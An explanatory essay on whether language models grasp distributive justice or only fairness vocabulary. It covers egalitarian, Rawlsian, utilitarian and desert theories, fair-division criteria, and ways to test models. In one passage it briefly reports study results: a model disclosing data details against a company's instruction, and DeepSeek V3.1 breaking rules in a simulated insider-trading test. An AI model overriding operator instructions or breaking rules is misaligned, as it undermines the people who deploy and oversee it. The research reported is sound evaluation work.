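# Whether Language Models Have Concepts of Distributive Justice Beyond Fairness Vocabulary

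## What makes a distribution just, and how models learn to talk about it

Distributive justice concerns who should get what when people divide benefits or burdens, such as an inheritance, hospital beds, overtime shifts or a tax bill. Philosophers have argued about it since Aristotle, and over the last century economists and computer scientists have turned parts of it into formulas. People now also put such questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models answer fluently in the usual words (fair, equal, deserve, greedy), but it is much less clear whether they grasp what makes a distribution just or have only learned which words tend to go together.

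Suppose a user asks a model to divide six blankets between two households and to "be fair", and the model gives three to each. At least three explanations fit this sensible answer. The word "fair" may have produced the even split, since it often appears near "equally" and "half each" in human writing (the word-association account). The model may split things evenly whatever the facts are (the rule-of-thumb account). Or the model may have detected that nothing in the request distinguishes the households, so neither has a claim to more (the concept account).

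If we remove "be fair" from the request and add that one household has a newborn baby and no heating, a model that still answers three and three has ignored a fact that most people would count. A model that gives the cold household five blankets has responded to something, but the answer alone doesn't show what. A distributive reason is a fact that bears on what share someone should get, such as need, effort, luck or a prior claim. Fairness vocabulary is the set of words that name or signal a judgement about shares. Ordinary requests usually contain both, so we have to remove the vocabulary to see how a model responds to the reasons alone. Removing it can also change the answer. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, describe the models they tested as "stubborn welfare-maximizer agents" when not explicitly asked for fairness.

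### The principles and their quarrels

Philosophers still start from a short definition in Roman law. The *Institutes* of Justinian, from the sixth century, define justice as the constant will "to render to each his due", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* treats this as the most plausible core of the idea. On this definition, justice concerns the claims of separate people and requires treating cases alike when they are alike in the relevant respects. Distributive justice adds a distributor and several people with claims on the same stock of goods. The definition leaves open what is due to whom. Rival theories answer that question differently, and philosophers call them conceptions of one shared concept.

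Under strict equality, the simplest principle of distributive justice, everyone should have the same level of material goods because people are moral equals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* gives the standard objection that everyone can be better off under an unequal distribution. If everyone gets the same oranges and apples, those who prefer apples will want to trade with those who prefer oranges, and both sides will gain even though they no longer have the same goods. On a larger scale, unequal pay may lead people to work more and so make everyone richer.

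John Rawls built his difference principle on that second point. The principle, set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), allows social and economic inequalities only where they most benefit the least advantaged. Utilitarians, from Jeremy Bentham onwards, want the greatest total benefit, whether they count it in pleasure or in satisfied preferences. Sufficiency is the view that everyone should have enough, and that inequality above that line is not objectionable. The line could be the philosopher David Miller's standard for need, a minimally decent life in a person's own society.

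A simple example shows how these four views differ. Two groups of equal size can live under one of three economic systems, which give them 10 and 10, 12 and 30, or 11 and 60. A strict egalitarian picks the first, Rawls the second and a utilitarian the third. Someone who cares about sufficiency and thinks 9 is enough accepts all three. Compared with Rawls's choice, the utilitarian's gives the poorer group one unit less and the richer group thirty more. Rawls objected that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss the way a good year makes up for a bad one in the same person's life.

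Need has long been a popular principle of distribution, but philosophers have written relatively little about it. Marx's formula, "to each according to his needs", assumed a society that had overcome scarcity. Where goods are scarce, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* suggests measuring a claim by the gap between what a person has and what would meet the need. A woman who requires 2,000 kilocalories a day and has 1,500 has a claim to 500. One natural reading is that supplies should be divided in proportion to these gaps, so a neighbour who is short by 1,000 would get twice as much. The major theories of justice mostly treat need as part of something else. Utilitarians count an unmet need as a source of frustration and give it no special priority over a strong desire. Rawls discusses the "precept of need" in one paragraph of a 600-page book.

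Desert ties shares to what people have done. Its defenders disagree over whether the basis should be the value of a person's contribution, the effort behind it or the burdens the person bore. In 1961 the sociologist George Homans expressed the idea as P1/P2 = R1/R2, where P is how highly each of two people rates on the relevant scale and R is the reward. *Judgments of Distributive Justice* quotes this formula as the basic rule of the subject. The obvious objection is that talent, and much of what people contribute, depends on luck. Luck egalitarians start from that objection. They accept inequalities that result from people's choices and want compensation for those that result from bad luck, such as a disability from birth.

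Robert Nozick denied that a just distribution has to fit a pattern. On his entitlement theory, a distribution is just if everyone got their holdings through just acquisition or just transfer, so we can't judge it by the shares alone. A 90–10 split may be just under this theory, while a 50–50 split that resulted from theft is not.

The economist Amartya Sen illustrated several of these theories with three children who want the same flute. Anne can play it, Bob is the poorest, and Carla made it. According to The Independent's review of his book, the utilitarian would give the flute to Anne, the economic egalitarian to Bob, and the libertarian to Carla. Sen concludes, according to The New Republic's *The Ideal and the Real*, that all three claims can withstand impartial scrutiny. If he is right, no examiner can mark a model's answer to the flute problem as simply correct or incorrect.

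The scene also shows that people can reach the same answer for different reasons. Aristotle would have given the flute to Anne because he held that scarce flutes should go to the best performers, while the utilitarian picks her because she will get the most pleasure from it. A model that names Anne might be following either line of thought, or neither.

An examiner can change one fact and check whether the shares change. Social scientists did this with people long before anyone did it with models. *Judgments of Distributive Justice* asked respondents to divide 12 grapefruit between Jones and Smith, who differed in at most one respect: how much grapefruit they required, how nutritious they believed it to be, or how much they liked it. In *On dividing justly* (1984), Yaari and Bar-Hillel used such ethical judgements to assess several distribution rules, including utilitarianism and maximin,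 which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible.

### The formal criteria

Fair division, a field that economics and computer science share, narrows the problem until a machine can check the answer. There are n people and a set M of goods that nobody can cut up. Person i attaches a value vᵢ(S) to every bundle S, usually the sum of the values of the goods in it. An allocation gives person i the bundle Aᵢ. Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, and Freeman, Sikdar and colleagues (2019), in *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Goods*, define the main criteria, to which utilitarians add the plain sum:

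- Envy-freeness (EF): vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every pair i, j. Nobody prefers another's bundle to their own.
- Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1): for every pair i, j where Aⱼ is not empty, vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ without g) for some good g in Aⱼ. Any envy disappears once one item leaves the envied bundle.
- Proportionality: vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(M)/n for every i. Each person gets at least 1/n of the total value, by their own valuation.
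- Equitability: vᵢ(Aᵢ) = vⱼ(Aⱼ) for every pair i, j. Everyone gets the same amount of value, each by their own valuation.
- Social welfare: Σᵢ vᵢ(Aᵢ), the sum of the values that all recipients get.
- Nash welfare: Πᵢ vᵢ(Aᵢ), the product of those values. It falls to zero if anyone ends up with nothing of value.

EF1 exists because EF is often impossible. If two people both want the only good available, one of them goes without, so every allocation fails EF, proportionality and equitability. EF1 can always be achieved by having people take turns, each picking their favourite among the goods that remain. Those who pick earlier in each round don't envy those who pick later. A later picker may envy an earlier one, but not if the earlier picker's first item is set aside, because the later picker then effectively chose first in every round. EF1 is weak, as Amanatidis and colleagues point out, since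 the one item it disregards could be a house. They also give a theorem that explains much of the interest in Nash welfare. Any allocation that maximises it satisfies EF1 and is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

Two people, A and B, have three goods to divide. A values the goods at 100, 55 and 30, and B values them at 40, 35 and 25. If each good must go to one of them, there are eight possible divisions.

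| Goods to A | Goods to B | A's value | B's value | Total | Gap | Product | EF | EF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | none | 185 | 0 | 185 | 185 | 0 | no | no |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 155 | 25 | 180 | 130 | 3,875 | no | no |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 130 | 35 | 165 | 95 | 4,550 | no | yes |
| 1 | 2, 3 | 100 | 60 | 160 | 40 | 6,000 | yes | yes |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 85 | 40 | 125 | 45 | 3,400 | no | yes |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 55 | 65 | 120 | 10 | 3,575 | no | yes |
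| 3 | 1, 2 | 30 | 75 | 105 | 45 | 2,250 | no | no |
| none | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | no | no |

A values every good more than B does, so the largest total, 185, comes from giving A everything. Giving A the first good and B the other two yields 100 and 60. That is the only envy-free division, the best one for whoever comes off worse, and the one with the highest product. It is also the only proportional division, since with two people and additive values EF and proportionality are the same test. (With three people they separate: someone may hold exactly a third of the total by her own valuation and still prefer a neighbour's bundle.)

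No division of the three goods is exactly equitable. The smallest gap, 10, comes from giving A the second good and B the rest, for 55 and 65. Compared with 100 and 60, A loses 45 and B gains 5. A strict egalitarian has some reason to accept that trade, but Rawls's concern for the worse off is a reason to reject it, because the lower value drops from 60 to 55. *Two-Person Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (Brams, Kilgour and colleagues, 2023) contrasts Bentham with Rawls on problems of this sort. But Rawls meant the difference principle for the basic institutions of a society and explicitly not for particular distributions, so a "Rawlsian" division of three goods uses the arithmetic of his principle without the theory behind it.

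The clash depends on the assumption that A's 100 and B's 40 are on the same scale. Without it, sums and gaps make no sense. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, took some of their test problems from the division website Spliddit, where each person's values always add up to 1,000. If A's values are likewise rescaled to total 100, as B's do, they become roughly 54, 30 and 16. The division that gives A only the first good now has the highest total as well, and no other division has a smaller gap. The disagreement came entirely from A's larger numbers. The formulas can't determine whether those numbers mean that A would benefit more or only that A uses larger numbers for the same benefit, which is a moral and factual question.

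A test problem can also be too simple to distinguish between the criteria. Freeman and colleagues prove that EF and equitability coincide when everyone values the goods identically. This is true of the six blankets, which is another reason why splitting them three and three reveals so little.

The bigger limitation is that these formulas have a single input, how much each person values each good. They leave out Carla's work on the flute, and they include the cold house only if someone has already converted the cold into a higher number. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) note in *Fair Like Us?* that the criteria they use do not include ones based on need or merit. The formulas are therefore much better for describing what a model did with the goods than for finding out why, since a model could pass EF every time without registering a distributive reason, or fail it for an excellent one.

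### How a model learns to talk about shares

A language model begins as a mathematical function whose billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, are set at random. Developers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce this penalty.

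Suppose the text is "the sisters divided the money" and the next token is "equally". A model that gave "equally" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Over trillions of tokens, the model becomes very good at continuing what people write. The procedure never checks whether the sisters should have divided the money equally.

Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good replies, and then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Cookson and colleagues trace the models' social understanding to the original training text and part of their ethical outlook to post-training. Post-training makes it even harder to tell whether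 a model has a concept of justice, because people may prefer answers that sound even-handed, and sounding even-handed is a separate skill from judging what is just.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands of them, called a hidden state. Each layer computes new hidden states from those of the layer below, including those at earlier tokens. The model then converts the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The newborn and the broken heating can affect the number of blankets only through these hidden states, so researchers can examine them as well as the answer. But the numbers are unlabeled, and a pattern that appears whenever a household is in need may be a response to the word "need" rather than to the need itself.

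Training text makes it hard to tell whether a model has concepts of distributive justice or only the vocabulary. People rarely describe a division without commenting on it, so in stories about wills, wages and birthday cake, words like "fair", "greedy" and "deserves" appear right beside the facts that prompted them. A model that tracked only the words would make many of the same predictions as one that tracked the facts. Deleting "fair" from a prompt does not fully separate the two, because "newborn" and "no heating" also often appear near words about giving and helping. A good answer to a famous case such as Sen's flute may also be recalled from the many reviews and lecture notes that discuss it.

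The best argument for the concept account also rests on this text. The people who wrote it were mostly responding to distributive reasons, which they expressed in many different wordings. A model that represented need as such might predict their sentences better, and with less capacity, than one that stored thousands of separate phrases about poverty, illness and cold. Training rewards better prediction, so it could have produced something like a grasp of need. The possibility is worth taking seriously, but only an experiment can show whether this happened in a given model. Agreement between models is weak evidence that it did. Cookson and colleagues suggest that the habits shared by the models of three companies may reflect largely the same training text, which could pass on a stock of phrases as easily as a concept.

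## Having a concept of fairness and using the word correctly

A person can use the word "fair" correctly without having the concept of fairness, or have the concept without knowing the word. A traveller with a phrasebook can say "that's fair" at the right moments in a language she doesn't speak, while a farmer who knows no English may divide water among his neighbours with great care for whose field is driest. Philosophers and psychologists have several accounts of what having a concept involves, and each would call for a different test of a language model.

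### What having a concept would involve

The classical theory, the oldest account of concepts, holds that a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that a thing meets if and only if it falls under the concept, as "unmarried man" defines "bachelor". This would make it easy to test whether a model has a concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists justice among the concepts that should have such a definition if the theory is right. But philosophers have spent decades on "knowledge" without finding a definition that everyone accepts, and the Roman formula for justice is too open-ended to serve as one.

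Some philosophers instead treat a concept as an ability. On this view, having the concept of a cat might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. For just distribution, the first of these abilities would mean telling just divisions from unjust ones, including unfamiliar ones. People disagree about the right answer in cases like Sen's flute, and a crude rule can do well on the rest. Someone who calls every equal split just and every unequal one unjust will agree with most people about how to divide a birthday cake. Psychologists have tested whether people rely on a similar shortcut, judging animals by their looks. If a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, most people, even children, still call it a dog, so they must be going by more than looks. The appearance of a division can also mislead. Ninety coins for one sister and ten for the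 other looks unjust until we learn that eighty of the coins repay a loan from the first sister.

The other half of the ability is drawing inferences. Someone who judges a division unjust should infer that somebody has a complaint about it and that there is some reason to change it. It is hard to say which inferences the concept requires. A libertarian infers from "Carla made the flute" that Carla should keep it, but a utilitarian doesn't. If having the concept meant accepting everything in one person's theory of justice, these two would have different concepts and their disagreement would be a misunderstanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for the "theory theory", on which a concept gets its content from its role in a person's wider theory of the subject. A sensible test would therefore include only the inferences that rival views of justice share.

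Gareth Evans proposed a further requirement in 1982, the generality constraint. A thinker who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. The same holds for language. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". Under this constraint, a model that gives Ana more water because her field is drier than Ben's should favour Ben when his is drier. It should also consider need when allocating kidneys or dividing burdens such as night shifts. A model that had only learned stock phrases about poverty could not apply them as freely to these cases.

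Philosophers disagree about how free the recombination has to be. Elisabeth Camp distinguishes a system that forms a new combination only when its input supplies one from a system that can form and use the combination unprompted. A model that answers prompts could easily pass the weaker test and fail the stronger. *The Generality of Particular Thought* (2010) objects to two arguments for Evans's constraint and defends a weaker constraint, so failure in some exotic case need not show that a model lacks the concept.

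Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations, the components of thoughts. A representation is part of a belief because of what it does. If Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, the two beliefs together can cause her to believe that Dave is taller than Ben. In a language model, the equivalent would be a pattern in the hidden states that arises whenever someone is in need, however the text conveys it, and that combines with patterns representing other reasons to change the shares the model assigns. Daniel Dennett's chess computer is the standard example of how behavior can suggest a representation that isn't there. It makes sense to say that the computer thinks it should get its queen out early, although nothing in its program has that content. A model could likewise act as if it weighed need while nothing inside it represented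 need. It would then have the concept on the ability view but not on the representation view.

People also judge some members of a category to be more typical than others. They rate apples as more typical fruit than plums, and are quicker to classify them as fruit. Prototype theory explains this with the claim that a thing falls under a concept when it has enough of the properties the concept encodes. Among just distributions, an even split between two people with equal claims would be a typical case, and a coin toss for a single kidney a much less typical one. Finding the same gradient in a model's judgements would be weak evidence that it has a concept of justice. Writers mention typical cases more often, so a model that tracked only word frequencies could reproduce the gradient in its answers or hidden states.

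These accounts may be compatible. Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis suggest that one concept can have several kinds of structure, with prototypes for quick sorting and something like a theory for considered judgement. Edouard Machery draws a more drastic conclusion from the same variety, that psychologists should stop talking about concepts. Treating facts about people as requirements for anything else to have concepts is also risky, since many features of human conceptual thinking could be systematic and important without being necessary for having a concept, as an author's reply in the *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface* allows. For distributive justice, the most telling requirements are that a model responds to the reasons that bear on fairness even when appearances mislead, that it can recombine those reasons, and that its internal representations of them drive its judgements.

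### Disagreeing about what is just

A model can meet all of these demands and still disagree with its examiner about what is fair. Rawls distinguished the concept of justice from the various conceptions of it. People with opposed principles can agree that just institutions draw no arbitrary distinctions between persons when assigning basic rights and duties, and that their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims, but disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin illustrated the distinction with a father who gives his children the concept of fairness, rather than a particular conception of it, by telling them not to treat others unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he doesn't want the children to stop at those, and he accepts that they might one day convince him that one of his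 examples was wrong.

The models that Hosseini and Khanna called welfare maximizers might have a utilitarian conception of fairness, so they don't necessarily lack the concept just because most people would have divided the goods differently. We would have better reason to doubt that a model has the concept if its division depended on something arbitrary, such as which household the prompt mentions first, or if no fact relevant to any conception of fairness affected it.

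*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) uses this idea to measure coherence without an answer key. It counts a model's policy as coherent if the model's verdicts respond to changes in the morally relevant features of a situation and otherwise stay the same. In one scenario, a customer asks a financial company's AI agent about data policies, and the company has told the agent to link to a web page rather than explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 followed the company's instruction in 85–90% of trials. Although the two models behaved in opposite ways, they got the highest scores in the scenario, 0.81 and 0.80 out of 1.

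The drawback is that a model can also score well by following a fixed habit. In a second scenario, about a chemical leak, several models deferred to the engineer however high the stakes rose, and this counted in their favour. Similarly, a model that always splits evenly might be a strict egalitarian or might be following a reflex. Changing what people already have would help to distinguish the two. Suppose one household has two blankets, another has none, and six more arrive. Anyone who thinks the households should end up with the same amount would give two of the new blankets to the first and four to the second, whereas a model that splits evenly by reflex would give three to each.

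A model may also change its conception of justice from one prompt to the next. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a recognised obstacle to testing, since a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. Such a model may still have a concept of justice. A philosophy teacher can divide an estate first as Rawls might and then as Nozick might, and we take this as a sign that she understands justice well. But she switches when someone asks her to, and if a model switched because of a stray comma, that would not be a sign of understanding.

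Few researchers have checked whether models can switch when asked. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of models' ethical competence and found that only 13 tested this. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, identifies a related gap: researchers have concentrated on what models value and neglected whether models can work out what those values require in practice. A model that endorses "to each according to need" but can't tell which household needs the blankets lacks the conception of justice that the phrase expresses.

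### Whether an outsider could learn the word

Calling a division "fair" seems to both describe it and approve of it. Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" for such ideas in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "kind", "selfish" and "cruel" as examples and contrasts them with thin concepts such as "right" and "bad", which evaluate without describing much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* counts "just" and "equitable" as thick. This matters for language models because, according to one argument, nobody can apply a thick word to new cases without seeing its evaluative point.

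John McDowell's version of the argument uses the word "chaste". If the word's descriptive content alone fixed what it applies to, an outsider with no grasp of the sexual morality behind it could learn to predict its use in new cases without ever understanding why anyone cared. McDowell thinks she plainly couldn't, so he concludes that descriptive content alone doesn't determine what the word applies to.

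The argument works at least as well for "fair". The locals call it fair to give two houses three blankets each, to give five and one when one house is freezing, to split coins ninety and ten when there is a loan to repay, and to toss a coin for a kidney. An outsider who looked only at the numbers would find nothing in common among these cases. McDowell's followers say the cases are "shapeless" in descriptive terms and that only an evaluative similarity unites them.

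R. M. Hare thought the outsider could apply the word to new cases by noticing how the old cases resemble one another and seeing that a new case resembles them too. He added that people can put a word like "chaste" in scare quotes and use it to pick out the same things without approving of them, which suggests that such a word could have a purely descriptive counterpart. Those on McDowell's side reply that the resemblances are themselves evaluative, so an outsider who notices them has already begun to see the word's evaluative point.

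Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka respond differently, using "just" as their example. On their analysis, calling a distribution "just" means that it is good and that it has certain features, as a distribution, that make any distribution with them good. The word doesn't specify these features, and an outsider could indeed not identify them without making value judgments, but the meaning still divides into a descriptive part and an evaluative part. The analysis also fits Rawls's distinction between the concept of justice and conceptions of it, since the concept leaves the good-making features unspecified and each conception specifies them differently.

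A language model is an unusual outsider, because its training text contains more of the locals' verdicts than any anthropologist could collect. If it judged new divisions as the locals do, that would not decide between Hare and McDowell. Hare could say that the model had extrapolated successfully, and McDowell could say that it had picked up the evaluative pattern. On either view, though, the model would have done more than associate words with words, provided that the new cases shared little wording with the old ones.

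McDowell's argument allows someone to have a concept without accepting its point. Williams thought an anthropologist must "grasp imaginatively" the point of a word like "chaste", which she can do without accepting it. Snoswell and colleagues similarly distinguish understanding moral reasons from acting on them, and they judge that current models are far better at understanding. A model might therefore have the concept of a just distribution and still divide things unjustly, so an unjust division alone doesn't show that it lacks the concept.

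### Three accounts and what they predict

A model that splits six blankets evenly between households that are alike could be relying on word association, a rule of thumb or a concept of fairness. These three accounts make different predictions when an examiner varies the wording and the reasons separately. Word association here includes associations with the text that usually surrounds fairness vocabulary. The concept account requires the model to use distributive reasons across wordings and settings.

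We write s(w, r) for the number of blankets household A gets when a prompt has wording w and reasons r. The word effect, s(w₁, r) − s(w₂, r), is the difference when only the wording changes. The reason effect, s(w, r₁) − s(w, r₂), is the difference when only the reasons change. The word-association account predicts a large word effect and little or no reason effect. The rule-of-thumb account predicts zero for both. The concept account predicts a word effect close to zero and a reason effect that has the same sign under every wording.

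| Six blankets for A and B | Word association | Rule of thumb | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be fair"; the households are alike | 3 to A | 3 to A | 3 to A |
| No fairness words; the households are alike | no clear prediction | 3 to A | 3 to A |
| "Be fair"; A's house is freezing | 3 to A | 3 to A | more than 3 |
| No fairness words; A's house is freezing | depends on other cue words | 3 to A | more than 3 |
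| No fairness words; A's house is freezing, but A is spending the winter in a heated flat | much as in the row above | 3 to A | about 3 |

The bottom row is the most useful, because A's need has gone while nearly all the words that usually accompany it remain. (The last column assumes a conception that counts need. For a model with a different conception, the examiner would have to vary a different reason.)

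The instruction to be fair also specifies which standard to use. A person who would otherwise give each item to whoever wants it most may divide things differently when told to be fair. So if a model changes its answer when "fair" is removed from the prompt, word association is only one possible explanation. Swapping one neutral wording for another is a cleaner test because it doesn't change the requested standard.

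A rule of thumb can gain exceptions. "Split evenly" might become "split evenly, but give more to anyone with a baby", then gain exceptions for illness and overtime. With enough exceptions, a model following the rule would give the same answers on every test case as a model that has the concept of fairness. The rule would fail only on combinations that no exception covers, so an examiner needs cases where several reasons apply at once.

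Results on other kinds of moral choice suggest that none of the accounts will be true in its pure form. Libert and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at each of five levels of stakes, and sampled 100 answers to every combination from each of nine models. None of the models is among the strongest now. At one level of stakes, paraphrasing alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an action by 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the rate changed by more than 50 points in at least one scenario.

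The stakes also affected the verdicts, mostly in an orderly way. In one scenario, the model had to decide whether to recommend an upgrade that a confused elderly customer had already declined because of the cost. As the price rose from a trivial fee to half a monthly pension, the same Claude model's rate of recommending it fell from 96% to 2%. Only five of the 27 pairings of model and scenario showed much back-and-forth as the stakes rose. Libert and colleagues think the data fit two hypotheses. Either the model has an underlying policy and the wording adds error to it, or the model has no policy beyond its responses to particular wordings. The concept account is right only if something like the first hypothesis is true, and the model's answers alone may not be enough to establish that.

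### From choices to a concept

An argument from test results to the possession of a concept needs four premises:

1. The model's choices track distributive reasons in scenarios that contain no fairness vocabulary.
2. The best explanation is that the model represents those reasons internally.
3. That representation guides its choices across different settings.
4. A system with such a representation has the concept of a just distribution.

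Tracking is harder to establish than it sounds, because test designers often pick out the relevant facts for the model. A designer who writes "A has a newborn and no heating" has already chosen two facts out of the thousands that are true of a household. Snoswell and colleagues call this "moral packaging" and found it in almost all the evaluations they surveyed. By their count, only one gave models a raw stream of information to search. Packaging affects results. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) found that models did better than non-expert people on standard vignettes but struggled to pick out what was morally relevant when irrelevant detail surrounded it.

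Better scenarios can meet this objection. UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, describes a proposal by Julia Haas and colleagues to vary many details in each test question, some morally relevant and some not. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but becomes acceptable if it hides a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. An allocation test could mention the broken heating in a long paragraph that also gives the colour of the front door and the name of the street. If the model's shares changed with the state of the heating but not with the colour of the door, that would justify the first premise, at least if the case was new to the model.

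A model may pass a test of fairness by imitation, which Haas and colleagues (2026), writing in *Nature*, call the facsimile problem. Freire and colleagues describe it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) states that nothing about the architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer seems to reflect. Asking the model to explain itself is not much help. Experimenters have planted a bias in a prompt and found explanations that justified the biased answer without mentioning the bias.

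Part of the reply is arithmetic. Three recipients with five yes-or-no facts about each make 2¹⁵ = 32,768 different cases, before anyone rewords them. A machine could handle them all by lookup only if someone had stored every answer, like "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by searching a giant table of possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not like this, since they can memorise only so much and they demonstrably produce text that was not in their training data. Haas and colleagues recommend unfamiliar, adversarial cases for much the same reason. (One of theirs involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.)

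Testing a model on new cases can rule out memorization, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts. A rule like "one extra blanket for every sad-sounding word" gives an answer in all 32,768 cases, just as a concept of fairness would.

Research on grammar shows how to test for more than correct word use. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", but a model that simply matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". Linguists wrote many test items of this kind, and modern models generally handle them well. Other researchers then erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, and the model chose the right verb less often. Millière and Buckner take this as strong evidence that the model uses the information. They also warn against the opposite error, which they call the redescription fallacy, of concluding that a model can only predict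 tokens because developers trained it to do that. Grammar is easier to test than fairness because everybody agrees on the right verb.

The grammar experiments also show that the third premise requires more than detecting "need" in a model's hidden states, because a pattern can be present there without affecting the model's answers. The pattern must also work in more than one setting. In the study by Libert and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the financial company. These scores hardly suggest that the model used the same capacity in both cases.

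Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation causally by altering it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. The best-known precedent is Kenneth Li and colleagues' study of a small model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. As Freire and colleagues recount, the model developed an internal representation of the board, and altering that representation changed its behaviour. Similarly, altering a representation of need should change how a model divides blankets, overtime and tax. Some unevenness would be acceptable, since people can reason well about family property and badly about taxation. But a representation that affected only the division of blankets would amount to a rule about blankets, which Evans's constraint would exclude.

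The fourth premise is philosophical and comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argue that text alone cannot give a system meaning. In their thought experiment, two stranded people exchange messages while a very intelligent octopus listens in until it can predict what each will write. The octopus then impersonates one of them. It succeeds in ordinary chat but fails when a good reply depends on circumstances it can't observe. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, and the octopus has had only the words. By the same reasoning, nothing in a language model could represent being cold, even if the model divided the blankets well.

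Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that meaning can come from conceptual role. Something is the concept of a dog because of the part it plays in inference, such as the step from "it is a dog" to "it is an animal", and a model could learn such connections from text. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gives this some support, reporting experiments in which models could derive concepts from verbal descriptions, in ways that depended on the other concepts in the context. Freire and colleagues doubt that the patterns inside models are enough like the inferences the theory describes, and *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* rejects the conceptual-role reply altogether.

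A second reply to Bender and Koller puts less weight on what is inside the model. Saul Kripke held that a name refers to someone through a causal connection, so people can talk about Gödel while knowing almost nothing true about him. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch builds on Kripke to argue that a language model's words can refer as well.

The octopus example seems to be a worse test for a concept of justice than for a concept of coldness. The octopus fails because it can't see the circumstances, but an allocation problem states them in writing. People arguing over shares also spell out how need, work, prior claims and complaints are connected, probably more fully than they describe what cold feels like. An official who has never gone hungry can divide rations by need. She doesn't fully understand hunger, but few would say she lacks the concept of a just ration. The fourth premise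 is therefore defensible for the relations between claims, but weaker for the experiences behind those claims. A critic who rejects it can still accept the other three premises, and would then have to agree that something in the model plays the role that a representation of need would play.

### When a failed test doesn't count against the concept

Suppose a model ignores the freezing house and gives three blankets to each household. It may not understand need, or something else may have kept it from applying that understanding. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to models, whose performance can depend on the prompt's format, how the text is divided into tokens, and limits on the output. A model without post-training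 may be unable to answer a psychological test in the required format, yet still assign the correct completion a higher probability than an incorrect one. Comparisons with people can also be uneven when the people get instructions and practice rounds but the model gets only the question.

In an allocation problem the shares have to add up, so a model that favours the cold household but gets the sum wrong may look indifferent to need. Post-training may also have taught the model to sound even-handed. The form of the question can change the answer too. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to reply briefly in their own words or pick from a list. Temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, also matters. In a simulated insider-trading test, Libert and colleagues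 found that DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at a temperature of zero and in 53.3% at 0.6.

The primatologist Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see human-like capacities in animals. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe a similar bias against machines that leads people to dismiss a capacity because it works in an unfamiliar way, or to hold models to standards humans would not meet either.

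The distinction between competence and performance is easy to abuse, because any failure can be attributed to performance. That explanation becomes defensible when someone identifies the obstacle, removes it and repeats the test. An examiner could remove the arithmetic and ask only which household should get more, compare the probabilities of the two answers, and try the question in several formats. If the model now favours the cold household, the original format caused the failure. If it still treats the households alike in all these tests, we have fairly good evidence that need plays no part in how it divides blankets.

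## How to write allocation scenarios without fairness terms

Infants and monkeys can't use the word "fair", so psychologists found ways to study fairness without it long before anyone tested a language model. Their findings are disputed, but their control conditions carry over well to written scenarios.

### Tests that never used the words

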